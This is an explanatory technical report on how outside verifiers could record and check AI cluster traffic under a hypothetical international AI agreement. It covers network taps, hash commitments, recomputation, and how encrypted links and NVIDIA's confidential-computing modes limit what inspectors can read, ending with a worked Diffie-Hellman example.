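# How encrypted fabrics and trusted execution environments hide AI cluster traffic from operators, manufacturers and inspectors

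## AI cluster links, taps and checking by recomputation

An AI cluster is a large group of processors that train or run AI models together. Fast links carry users' prompts into the cluster, answers out of it, and very large arrays of numbers between the processors. Several researchers have proposed recording this traffic so that an outside party can later check what the cluster did, mainly in case governments one day agree to limits on AI. The check works only if somebody can read the record, but links inside clusters are increasingly encrypted, and some of the keys exist only in a sealed region of the chip that even the company running the machine cannot read.

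### From the chip to the edge of the data centre

AI clusters do their arithmetic on accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Each server holds several accelerators and one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and assign work. The CPU and GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, so program code and input data typically reach the GPU that way. GPUs exchange data with each other over a faster link, which is NVLink on NVIDIA's machines. One Cisco server design divides traffic in the usual way. NVLink connects eight GPUs, eight network cards carry traffic to other servers in the cluster, and two more cards carry traffic to external systems.

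NVLink can now connect GPUs in different servers. A 2025 presentation by Meta describes NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single rack in which 72 GPUs form one NVLink group with 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory. Beyond the rack, traffic travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a parts list for a reference cluster, includes 127 GPU servers, 48 InfiniBand switches for the traffic between GPUs, and separate Ethernet switches for management. Storage often has its own network. A network that joins processors, servers and storage inside a cluster is called a fabric. Engineers call traffic within the data centre east-west, and traffic between the data centre and the outside world north-south.

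*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how traffic differs between an AI cluster's networks. The north-south links carry user prompts, the model's answers, training scripts, scheduling commands and administrators' logins. The storage fabric carries training data and model weights, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The compute fabric between GPUs carries raw intermediate values, namely activations (a model's internal results on the way to an answer) and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights). Clusters have no standard layout, and some run storage and management traffic through the same switches.

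The traffic volumes differ even more. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot at full load sends out about 0.77 gigabits per second. Most of that is formatting, because each token (a word or a piece of one) is sent in a wrapper of roughly 250 bytes. The compute fabric above the same unit has 256 fibres, each running at 400 gigabits per second. Most of the proposals therefore start at the edge of the building, where capturing everything would cost about 0.01% of the price of the data centre, even if the traffic were a hundred times heavier than estimated. Cankaya considers only random sampling practical on the compute fabric, at 0.2% to 1.5%.

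A tap is a device that copies the traffic on a link. On optical fibre it can be passive, a piece of fused glass that diverts some of the light and lets the rest through. An active tap receives the signal and resends it, which adds delay but allows the device to clean the traffic. Copper cables, which connect the GPUs inside an NVL72 rack, cannot be split passively. Optical taps cannot reach traffic that stays inside the rack unless the makers of the switches or signal repeaters help.

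### The parties, and why anyone would record the traffic

The **operator** runs the cluster's hardware and host software. In an inspection, the operator is also the party under scrutiny, which much of the literature calls the "prover". The **tenant** is the party whose software runs on the machines. It may be an AI company renting capacity or the operator itself. The **manufacturer** designs the chip, certifies its identity key and signs its firmware. The **verifier** checks whether the operator's declarations about the cluster's use are true.

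The verifier in these proposals is usually a foreign government or a body acting for one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. The verifier has to check that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. Taps are relevant to both checks, but Baker and colleagues treat them as only one of six layers, alongside security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

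Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that a government might want to test, such as that a cluster is only running finished models (inference), not training new ones, that the model in service is the one that passed certain safety tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, also reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The agreement that would need such tools is still hypothetical. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still exploring in late November what the two countries could and could not do together.

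Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that totals reveal too little, although a power meter is much simpler than recording traffic. The number of operations in a training run, or the share of a cluster that does training, will not show whether somebody used an approved model for a banned purpose. To check rules of that kind, the verifier needs evidence that identifies each workload, down to a single pass of data through the model. The prompts and answers sent over the network come closest to that.

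### The check on an unencrypted link

The following example of the check combines Cankaya's two papers. A customer sends a question over an unencrypted link to a model on a monitored group of servers.

1. The operator declares the workload: which model, which software, which settings. It also keeps a manifest, a list that matches stretches of traffic to jobs.
2. A tap copies the traffic in both directions and computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short value of fixed length that a public formula derives from the data. Changing a single bit gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one.
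3. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. Each hash is now a commitment: it fixes the data at that moment, so a later substitution will show. The operator receives an identical copy through a passive splitter and recomputes the hashes to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them.
4. The operator stores the data itself.
5. Weeks or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them.
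6. The operator feeds the matching data into a verification cluster, a secured facility that checks the data without showing it to the verifier. The cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the commitment.
7. The cluster then runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the output with the recorded answer. Only a short verdict comes out.

Of the two comparisons near the end, matching the hash proves that these are the bytes that crossed the wire, but not where they came from. Recomputation ties the bytes to the declared model and settings.

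In Cankaya's research note on taps, the tap timestamps each hash. The later system overview instead has both parties record when the hash arrives, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could hide a message. Storage is a harder problem. An operator can plausibly store all the north-south traffic, but there is far too much east-west traffic to keep, so the tap would have to store its own samples of it or the operator would have to regenerate the data on demand. Any copy must be exact, since one wrong bit changes the hash.

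An operator that cannot produce the data, or produces data with the wrong hash, has failed the challenge outright. A failed recomputation is murkier. The declaration may have been false, but a fault in the equipment could have caused the mismatch too, and Cankaya's overview leaves it to the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate. (GPUs also round their arithmetic in ways that can shift between runs, which makes exact recomputation a problem of its own.)

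Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of the cluster's size. This holds only if every check of a false record exposes it, and only for traffic that passed through a tap. These odds still suit treaty verification, because a government that cheats usually wants to stay hidden, and a single failed check may be enough to expose it.

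### The Secure Gateway Device and the low-trust system

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed design for the tap. Its Secure Gateway Device is an active tap for north-south traffic. It usually sits just inside the gateway where the operator removes TLS, the encryption that protects internet traffic, so the device receives readable data.

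Besides hashing traffic, the device has the harder job of stopping an operator from smuggling out the results of a secret workload in parts of the traffic that carry no content, such as port numbers, padding bytes or the gaps between packets. It overwrites the free fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Either party could hide a message in those values if it chose them, so each party's generator first commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device uses a combination of the two. Passive splitters let each party watch what the other's hardware emits, so they do not need a chip that both trust. This matters because the paper finds no reliable way to prove to a hostile state that a chip has no hidden flaws.

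One large gap remains. If recomputation has to tolerate small deviations in the model's answers, the operator can hide data in them, at about 0.1 bits per token by the paper's estimate. With 200,000 GPUs at full load, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped links, and relies on guards and sensors to ensure this.

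Cankaya's system overview describes a verification cluster inside the operator's facility, so confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The cluster has at least three separate computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All the computers receive the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only when they agree. Each can hand the heavy computation to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip, because the chip receives the claimed inputs but not the claimed answer, so it cannot fake a match.

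### How far the work has come

These are all proposals. Cankaya presents the overview as a working draft and asks readers to find mistakes. The Secure Gateway Device exists as a written design and a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at a data centre's edge runs at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

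The individual components are more mature than the complete system. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic, and other researchers have built a packet-cleaning device on a programmable switch at 100 gigabits per second, but neither system had to satisfy two hostile governments at once. Amodo Design is building a pilot of the recomputation check, with taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools were not ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026, which is consistent with the engineers' own reports.

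Some related methods don't rely on network traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses H200 measurements to test declarations against the electric current a GPU draws. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given response.

### Ciphertext, keys and trusted execution environments

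Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. A session key is a secret key that protects the traffic of one session between two devices. The common cipher for fast links is AES-GCM. Besides the key $K$ it takes a nonce $N$, a number that must never occur twice with the same key. The sender joins the nonce to a counter $i$, scrambles the pair with the AES function, and combines the result bit by bit with a 16-byte block of plaintext $P_i$:

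$$C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N \,\|\, i)$$

A receiver with the same key and nonce can generate the same scrambled bytes and remove them to recover the message. The nonce changes with each message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. To detect tampering, the sender also attaches a tag, a short value it computes from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ.

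A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents are meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host software can read the memory of every program, including session keys. In a TEE, the processor blocks this access so that a tenant can run sensitive work on somebody else's machine. This also creates a problem for verifiers, because the operator cannot read the session keys and so cannot provide them.

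Tenants commonly use a TEE in the form of a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can host several. Normally the host can read all of them. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a TEE, which hides its memory from the host. The operator still supplies the power and network connection and can switch the machine off.

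Attestation lets an outsider check what code has been loaded in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware hashes the firmware and software as they load, then signs a report of the hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A tenant checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones before sending any secrets. The report identifies the code at loading time but does not record what the code later processed. Relying on the report also requires trusting the manufacturer. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to accept that, which is why the low-trust design does not use TEEs.

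The operator's cluster may still contain encrypted links. A tap on such a link can hash the ciphertext, and the operator can store the ciphertext and produce it when challenged. But the verification cluster has to compare the data with the output of a declared workload, and it can't read ciphertext.

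## Listing the links and who holds each key

A verifier who wants to use recorded traffic first needs a list of the cluster's links. For each link, the list should state whether the traffic is encrypted, where the encryption begins and ends, where the session key is stored, and who could copy it. The last item matters most because an operator who can copy the key can decrypt the recording later, but the operator cannot copy a key that exists only inside a TEE.

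Two identical racks can need different entries, because NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their links only in a confidential-computing mode that somebody has to switch on. Encryption can also be layered. A user's message can travel inside one encrypted session, which travels inside a second one between two switches, so a verifier who obtains only the outer key will find more ciphertext.

### Connections to the outside world

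Most people reach an AI service over TLS. The user's device and a server at the edge of the provider's network agree on a session key, and the edge server decrypts the traffic before passing it on. The message may then cross the data centre in plaintext or under new encryption that the provider controls. The provider has the plaintext either way, so the TLS key hardly matters. The Secure Gateway Device depends on this arrangement.

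The provider and the operator can be different companies. An AI company that rents a cluster may terminate TLS in its own software on the rented machines. The company then holds the key, but the operator can also get it unless the software runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM).

Some consumer services now go further and keep the user's request encrypted until it reaches a TEE. Examples are Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025. Before sending anything, the user's device checks which software the server is running. It then encrypts the request so that only the TEE can read it, and the company's edge servers and load balancers forward ciphertext. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, which makes it manufacturer, tenant and operator, but it built the system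 so that its staff cannot read the requests.

These services prevent a verifier from reading traffic at the edge of the building, the cheapest and most informative place to put a tap, because plaintext isn't available on either side of the gateway. The user's device holds the session key, at least for a while, but no one will run an inspection by collecting keys from millions of phones.

### Between servers, and out to storage

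Operators can also encrypt traffic within the data centre. MACsec protects Ethernet traffic on a single cable, so each switch along the route decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next cable. With IPsec, the sending machine encrypts the data, the receiving machine decrypts it, and the switches in between forward ciphertext. PSP, which Google designed for its own data centres, similarly encrypts individual connections and is well suited to encryption in the network card. In ordinary use, the keys are stored in the operator's switches, network cards or host software, where the operator can copy them if it plans ahead.

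NVIDIA is moving more of this work into the network hardware. *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a network card, ConnectX-9, with built-in engines for IPsec and PSP. The platform also includes BlueField-4, a network card that has its own 64-core processor and encrypts traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, twice the rate of its predecessor. BlueField runs the network, storage and security services separately from the server's main processors, so a tenant who controls the whole server still cannot interfere with them. The operator would be able to reach keys on such a card but the tenant would not, which is the reverse of a TEE.

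Confidential mode changes the path data takes to the cables between servers. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's driver release notes for August 2025 list that feature as incompatible with confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2025). Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found it still blocked in June 2026. Data bound for another server therefore has to go from the GPU to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts it, and then to the network card.

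The TEE does not protect traffic on that last stretch. Asad and Grunseid observed that the virtual machine's disk and network traffic passes through memory that it shares with the host. A tenant who wants to hide this traffic from the operator has to encrypt it inside the virtual machine first, using TLS or IPsec. The same fibre between two servers might therefore carry plaintext, ciphertext under the operator's key, or ciphertext under a key that only the tenant's TEE holds. The verifier has to find out which software set up the session, because the cable looks the same in all three cases.

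Storage traffic needs two entries, one for data in transit and one for data at rest. Encryption in transit protects data moving from server to disk, typically with keys on the network card and the storage system. According to Cankaya, NVIDIA is introducing encryption on the storage fabric and NVLink. Encryption at rest protects the stored file, and somebody must keep its key for as long as the file exists.

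A confidential virtual machine usually receives the key that decrypts the model after it passes attestation, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes. The model's owner has that key before the session and normally keeps it afterward. This helps the verifier, because a recording of the encrypted weights on their way from storage could be decrypted later if the owner cooperates, unless a second layer of encryption with a short-lived key also protected the transfer.

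### PCIe: staging buffers and inline encryption

Inside the server, the CPU blocks every outside device, including the GPU, from a confidential virtual machine's memory. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways around this.

The older method uses a staging area known as a bounce buffer. Sending data to the GPU takes three steps:

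1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data with AES-GCM.
2. The driver writes the ciphertext to a region of memory that the host can also read.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts it inside its own protected memory and checks the tag.

Results return by the same route. The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a new key at the start, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the host software can't access it.

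The tenant may be able to copy the key while the session lasts. Asad and Grunseid traced the cryptographic work on a B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, and found that it ran in OpenSSL, an ordinary encryption library, inside the tenant's virtual machine. Their probe recorded 17,505 decryption calls while 8.25 gigabytes of data came back from the GPU. The key is therefore probably in memory that the tenant controls. Neither document describes anyone copying it.

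The newer method moves the encryption into the PCIe hardware. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts data as it leaves one PCIe port and decrypts it as it arrives at the other. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how the virtual machine checks a GPU and admits it to the protected area. The GPU can then read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging copy. The CPU and GPU must both support the method, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

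Replacing the bounce buffer with IDE would make the traffic harder to record. A bounce buffer leaves ciphertext in memory that the operator can read, so the operator could save a copy with software alone. With IDE, the ciphertext exists only on the connection between the two ports, and capturing it would take a physical probe. The key also moves from the driver to the ports, so the tenant probably could no longer copy it.

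The August 2025 white paper lists IDE and TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a suitable CPU and firmware, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month cover only bounce buffers. In April 2026 Cankaya wrote that the B200 uses a version of PCIe without native TDISP support and that only its successor, the B300, officially has the newer version. The white paper does not distinguish between the two GPUs. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system, so the bounce buffer was still the working method on the B200 in mid-2026.

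### NVLink across three generations

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At first a confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU, so there was no NVLink traffic to protect. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. The white paper and the release notes both confirm that this mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Elsewhere, the white paper states that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, and an inspector who relied on that sentence would wrongly list Hopper's NVLink traffic as encrypted.

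Unencrypted NVLink traffic is of limited use to the verifier, because the eight GPUs exchange it over copper links that a passive tap can't reach.

Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, using dedicated circuits in the chips. The white paper of August 2025 describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share a virtual machine and encrypt the NVLink traffic between them, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allow only one B200 per virtual machine and describe the limit as temporary. In the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who tried eight GPUs reported that NVLink did not show up. Someone replied that a later release would include the feature, and the user later confirmed that it worked with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid used version 595 for their measurements. The inventory should therefore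 include the driver version for a B200 server, since the same machine could not encrypt NVLink traffic in August 2025 but can with newer drivers.

The large GB200 NVL72 racks are a harder case because they combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's own CPU, and a TEE that spans the two needs support from both. NVIDIA's comparison of its CPUs lists confidential computing as "NA" on Grace and "Supported" on its successor, Vera. Version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for its confidential-container software, includes the B200 with AMD or Intel CPUs but no Grace system. The only contrary evidence is a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. A user asked whether the missing support on a small desktop chip extended to all Grace Blackwell products, including the GB200, and was told it was specific to the small chip. This reply is weak evidence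 against NVIDIA's own specifications, so the safer entry for a GB200 rack is that it has no confidential mode covering both CPU and GPU.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is supposed to turn the whole rack into one TEE. NVIDIA lists encryption on NVLink between all 72 GPUs, on NVLink-C2C (which connects CPUs directly to GPUs and to other CPUs), and on PCIe through IDE and TDISP. ConnectX-9 separately offers IPsec and PSP for traffic that leaves the rack.

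NVIDIA's description leaves open whether the NVLink switches decrypt the traffic. The switches in a Vera Rubin rack can add up numbers from different GPUs as they pass through, which speeds up training. They can't do that with AES-GCM ciphertext, so either confidential mode gives up this feature or the switches hold keys too and decrypt the data. Switches that decrypt data would interest a verifier, because one of Cankaya's ideas for tapping copper links is a modified switch that copies traffic from its internal circuits. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks multicast, a related feature in which the switch sends one GPU's data to several others. This hints that confidential mode on Vera Rubin gives up the addition feature.

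*NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Supermicro, a server maker, had begun shipping them by the end of September, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as supporting confidential computing, though version 1.0.0 of the detailed list omits it. None of this shows that any customer has turned on encryption across a full rack, and it would be unwise to assume so after the delay with Blackwell.

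| Hardware | CPU–GPU link in confidential mode | GPU–GPU link in confidential mode | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU per VM | Encrypted, bounce buffer | None | NVIDIA, August 2025 |
| Hopper, eight GPUs per VM | Encrypted, bounce buffer | Plaintext | NVIDIA, August 2025 |
| B200, up to eight GPUs per VM | Encrypted, bounce buffer | Encrypted, with driver 590 or later | Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 |
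| B300, up to eight GPUs per VM | Encrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Probably no confidential mode | Probably no confidential mode | NVIDIA, 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, as announced | Encrypted across 72 GPUs, as announced | NVIDIA, 2026 |

### The inventory

The next table covers the cluster link by link. "By design" means that the maker intends the keys to stay in the hardware. It does not mean that an attacker couldn't extract them. Some entries on who could copy a key are inferences from where the encryption takes place.

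| Link | Encrypted? | Where encryption begins and ends | Where the key lives | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to ordinary AI service (TLS) | Yes | User's device to provider's edge server | Both ends | The user, and whoever runs the edge server |
| User to private-inference service | Yes | User's device to TEE | Both ends | Only the user's device, by design |
| Ethernet cable with MACsec | If the operator enables it | One end of the cable to the other | Switches and network cards | Operator |
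| Server to server, IPsec or PSP run by the host or network card | If the operator enables it | Sending server to receiving server | Host software or network cards | Operator |
| Server to server, encrypted inside confidential VMs | If the tenant does it | VM to VM | TEE at each end | Tenant |
| Server to storage, in transit | If the operator enables it | Server's network card to storage system | Both ends | Operator |
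| Files that the tenant encrypted before storing them | If the tenant does it | Tenant's software, on writing and on reading | Tenant's key store, and the TEE during use | Tenant |
| CPU to GPU over PCIe, ordinary mode | No | – | – | – |
| CPU to GPU over PCIe, bounce buffer | Yes | Driver in the VM to GPU | VM's memory and GPU | Probably the tenant, while the VM runs |
| PCIe with IDE and TDISP | Yes | PCIe port to PCIe port | Port hardware | Nobody, by design |
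| NVLink, ordinary mode or Hopper's eight-GPU mode | No | – | – | – |
| NVLink, Blackwell in confidential mode | Yes | GPU to GPU | GPU hardware, possibly also the switches | Nobody, by design |
| NVLink and NVLink-C2C, Vera Rubin in confidential mode | As announced | Chip to chip within the rack | Chips, possibly also the switches | Nobody, by design |

Where the table names the tenant, an operator that runs its own models could copy the key as well.

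### Accelerators from other makers

NVIDIA's plans may not be typical of the industry. Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, Cerebras and Groq do not encrypt the links between their accelerators, and that most frontier AI compute therefore runs on unencrypted internal fabrics. If so, verifiers could start work without solving the problem of encrypted links.

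NVIDIA's own documents support the claim as it applies to NVIDIA, at least for machines in service when Cankaya wrote. Hopper servers leave NVLink in plaintext even in confidential mode, the B200 could not encrypt it until some time after August 2025, and the Grace-based racks apparently have no full confidential mode. The feature is also optional on every machine that has it. These documents don't report how many clusters have turned it on, but the share was very likely small.

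The claim about the other makers rests only on Cankaya's statement and supports Cankaya's own case that network taps are workable, so it should stay provisional. A verifier would want the maker's documentation for the exact chip before relying on it, because a statement about a whole product family can become outdated after one new model or even one driver release, as happened with the B200.

Company names are also becoming a poor guide. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now sells a Groq accelerator as part of the Vera Rubin platform, and that the combined system entered full production in August. An inspector could find Groq chips next to a rack whose own links are all encrypted, and would need to list the connection between them separately.

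Cankaya's statement also concerns only the links between accelerators. The TPUs in a cluster can exchange plaintext while the operator runs IPsec between buildings, or while users' sessions end inside a TEE. Google runs Private AI Compute on TPUs, so the prompts may be unreadable at the edge of the building even if the accelerator links carry plaintext.

### What the encryption costs

Whether operators turn on confidential mode depends partly on how much it slows their machines. The most detailed measurements for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and so have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Their method rules out some easy ways of understating it. They ran each workload twice on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files, and changed only the GPUs' confidential setting and the type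 of virtual machine. They also rebooted before each run, after an early test without a reboot showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, corrected software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Inference on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers (256 tokens) | About 14% |
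| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps take about 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Steps take about 24% longer |

The paper's headline figures are 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for poorly configured systems and 10–13% for training. The rows for short answers and 8-bit training fall outside these ranges, and both are realistic uses.

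Arithmetic on the GPU costs almost nothing extra. The slowdown comes from the links, and in inference a large part of it comes from the commands that the CPU sends to start each piece of work. Confidential mode encrypts the command channel too, which raises the cost of one command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. If producing the next token takes $n$ separate commands, the added time is

$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s}$$

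In one test with a common serving program, $n$ was about 185, which predicts a delay of 2.27 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2.28 milliseconds on a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Sending fewer commands reduces the delay. In a synthetic test, bundling all the commands into one recorded sequence cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

The 34–39% loss comes instead from how serving software copies each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. In confidential mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU sits idle between steps. Moving the copy to a background process recovers nearly all of the loss, but this fix was not yet standard in the common serving programs when the paper appeared.

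Software can't eliminate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Bandwidth between GPUs fell by 10–18% in the tests, and short messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training slows the most because the GPUs constantly exchange large arrays. When a model answers a prompt, it sends a lot of traffic over NVLink while processing the prompt and little while generating the answer, so the slowdown is proportionally smaller for long answers than for short ones.

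NVIDIA's own test on eight-GPU B300 hardware gives similar results. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen combinations of load and prompt length in its table reach that level. Throughput losses range from 1.0% to 7.5% and average 3.9%.

A capacity loss of this size is unlikely to stop providers from running inference in TEEs. Once its engineers have corrected the software, a provider that serves hospitals or banks can offer them hardware-enforced privacy by giving up a few percent of its capacity. An operator that only wanted to make its traffic unreadable to inspectors could do so with the same loss.

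Frontier training is less likely to move to confidential mode soon. An extra 13% on each step is expensive in a large run, and the tests covered only a single server. Large runs use many servers, where confidential mode removes the direct path between network card and GPU memory, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on performance. Cankaya considers NVIDIA's confidential computing too immature for production training and expects fast encrypted transfers between servers to require Rubin hardware or later. Verifiers will probably lose the ability to read customers' prompts and answers well before they lose the ability to read training traffic.

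## How a protected session makes and destroys its keys

A confidential virtual machine and its GPU create session keys when the virtual machine starts and are supposed to delete them when it stops. A verifier who later wants to decrypt a recording of their traffic would need a key that should no longer exist. Whether anyone could still recover that key depends on how the virtual machine and GPU created it.

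*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account, based on a single H100 assigned to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the researchers could add logging code to trace what the drivers did. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, is closed, so they could observe only its calls to other software. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU and inferred its behavior from NVIDIA's talks and patents. The virtual machine's half of the session is therefore much better established than the GPU's.

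### Secure boot and the handshake

Besides the processors that do the arithmetic, an H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs the GPU's control software, and then a security processor called SEC2. Each runs its firmware only after NVIDIA's signature on it has been verified. This process, called secure boot, ensures that the code that will handle the session keys came from NVIDIA, but it doesn't create the keys.

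NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, then opens a session with the GSP. The session uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF that lets hardware components authenticate each other and agree on keys. Engineers from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and Alibaba contributed to version 1.4.0, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). In February 2026 the SPDM documents became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

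Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, describe a handshake that borrows heavily from TLS 1.3. Applied to a driver and a GPU, it runs as follows:

1. The driver and the GPU agree on a version of SPDM and on the algorithms they will use.
2. The driver picks a random private value and computes a public value from it. It sends the public value along with a fresh random number.
3. The GPU picks its own private value and sends back a public value and a random number. It signs a transcript of the messages so far with its long-term key, and adds a hash that only a holder of the new shared secret could compute.
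4. The driver checks the signature, computes the shared secret and checks the hash. It replies with a similar hash, which the GPU checks and confirms.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, attestation comes after the key exchange, and CUDA programs can run only once attestation has succeeded. The driver therefore briefly shares keys with a GPU that the tenant has not finished checking, but no tenant data has reached the GPU yet.

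### Diffie-Hellman in small numbers

The Diffie-Hellman method lets the two ends compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper can't compute, even after copying both public values from the link.

Both ends start from two numbers that everybody may know, here a prime $p = 23$ and a base $g = 5$. All results are remainders after division by 23, which "mod 23" denotes. The driver picks the private value 6 and the GPU picks 15. Each raises 5 to its private value and sends the result:

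$$5^{6} \bmod 23 = 8 \qquad\qquad 5^{15} \bmod 23 = 19$$

Each end then raises the number it received to its own private value:

$$19^{6} \bmod 23 = 2 \qquad\qquad 8^{15} \bmod 23 = 2$$

The answers agree because both equal 5 raised to the power 6 × 15. For the next session, both ends pick new private values and compute a different secret.

| | First session | Second session | In the recording? |
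|---|---|---|---|
| Prime and base | 23 and 5 | 23 and 5 | Yes |
| Driver's public value | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| GPU's public value | 19 | 10 | Yes |
| Driver's private value | 6 | 4 | No |
| GPU's private value | 15 | 3 | No |
| Shared secret | 2 | 18 | No |

(In the second session the driver's private and public values are both 4 by coincidence.)

Someone who recorded the first session has 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the private values 6 and 15 or the secret 2. Multiplying the public values 8 and 19 doesn't give the secret. Divided by 23, their product leaves a remainder of 14, the same as 5 to the power 6 + 15, while the secret is the remainder of 5 to the power 6 × 15. To get the secret, the recorder needs at least one private value.

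With numbers this small, the recorder can find a private value by trial. The successive powers of 5 leave remainders of 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8. The sixth matches the driver's public value, so the driver's private value is 6, and raising 19 to the sixth power and taking the remainder gives the secret. Finding the exponent from the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and this example has only 22 exponents to try.

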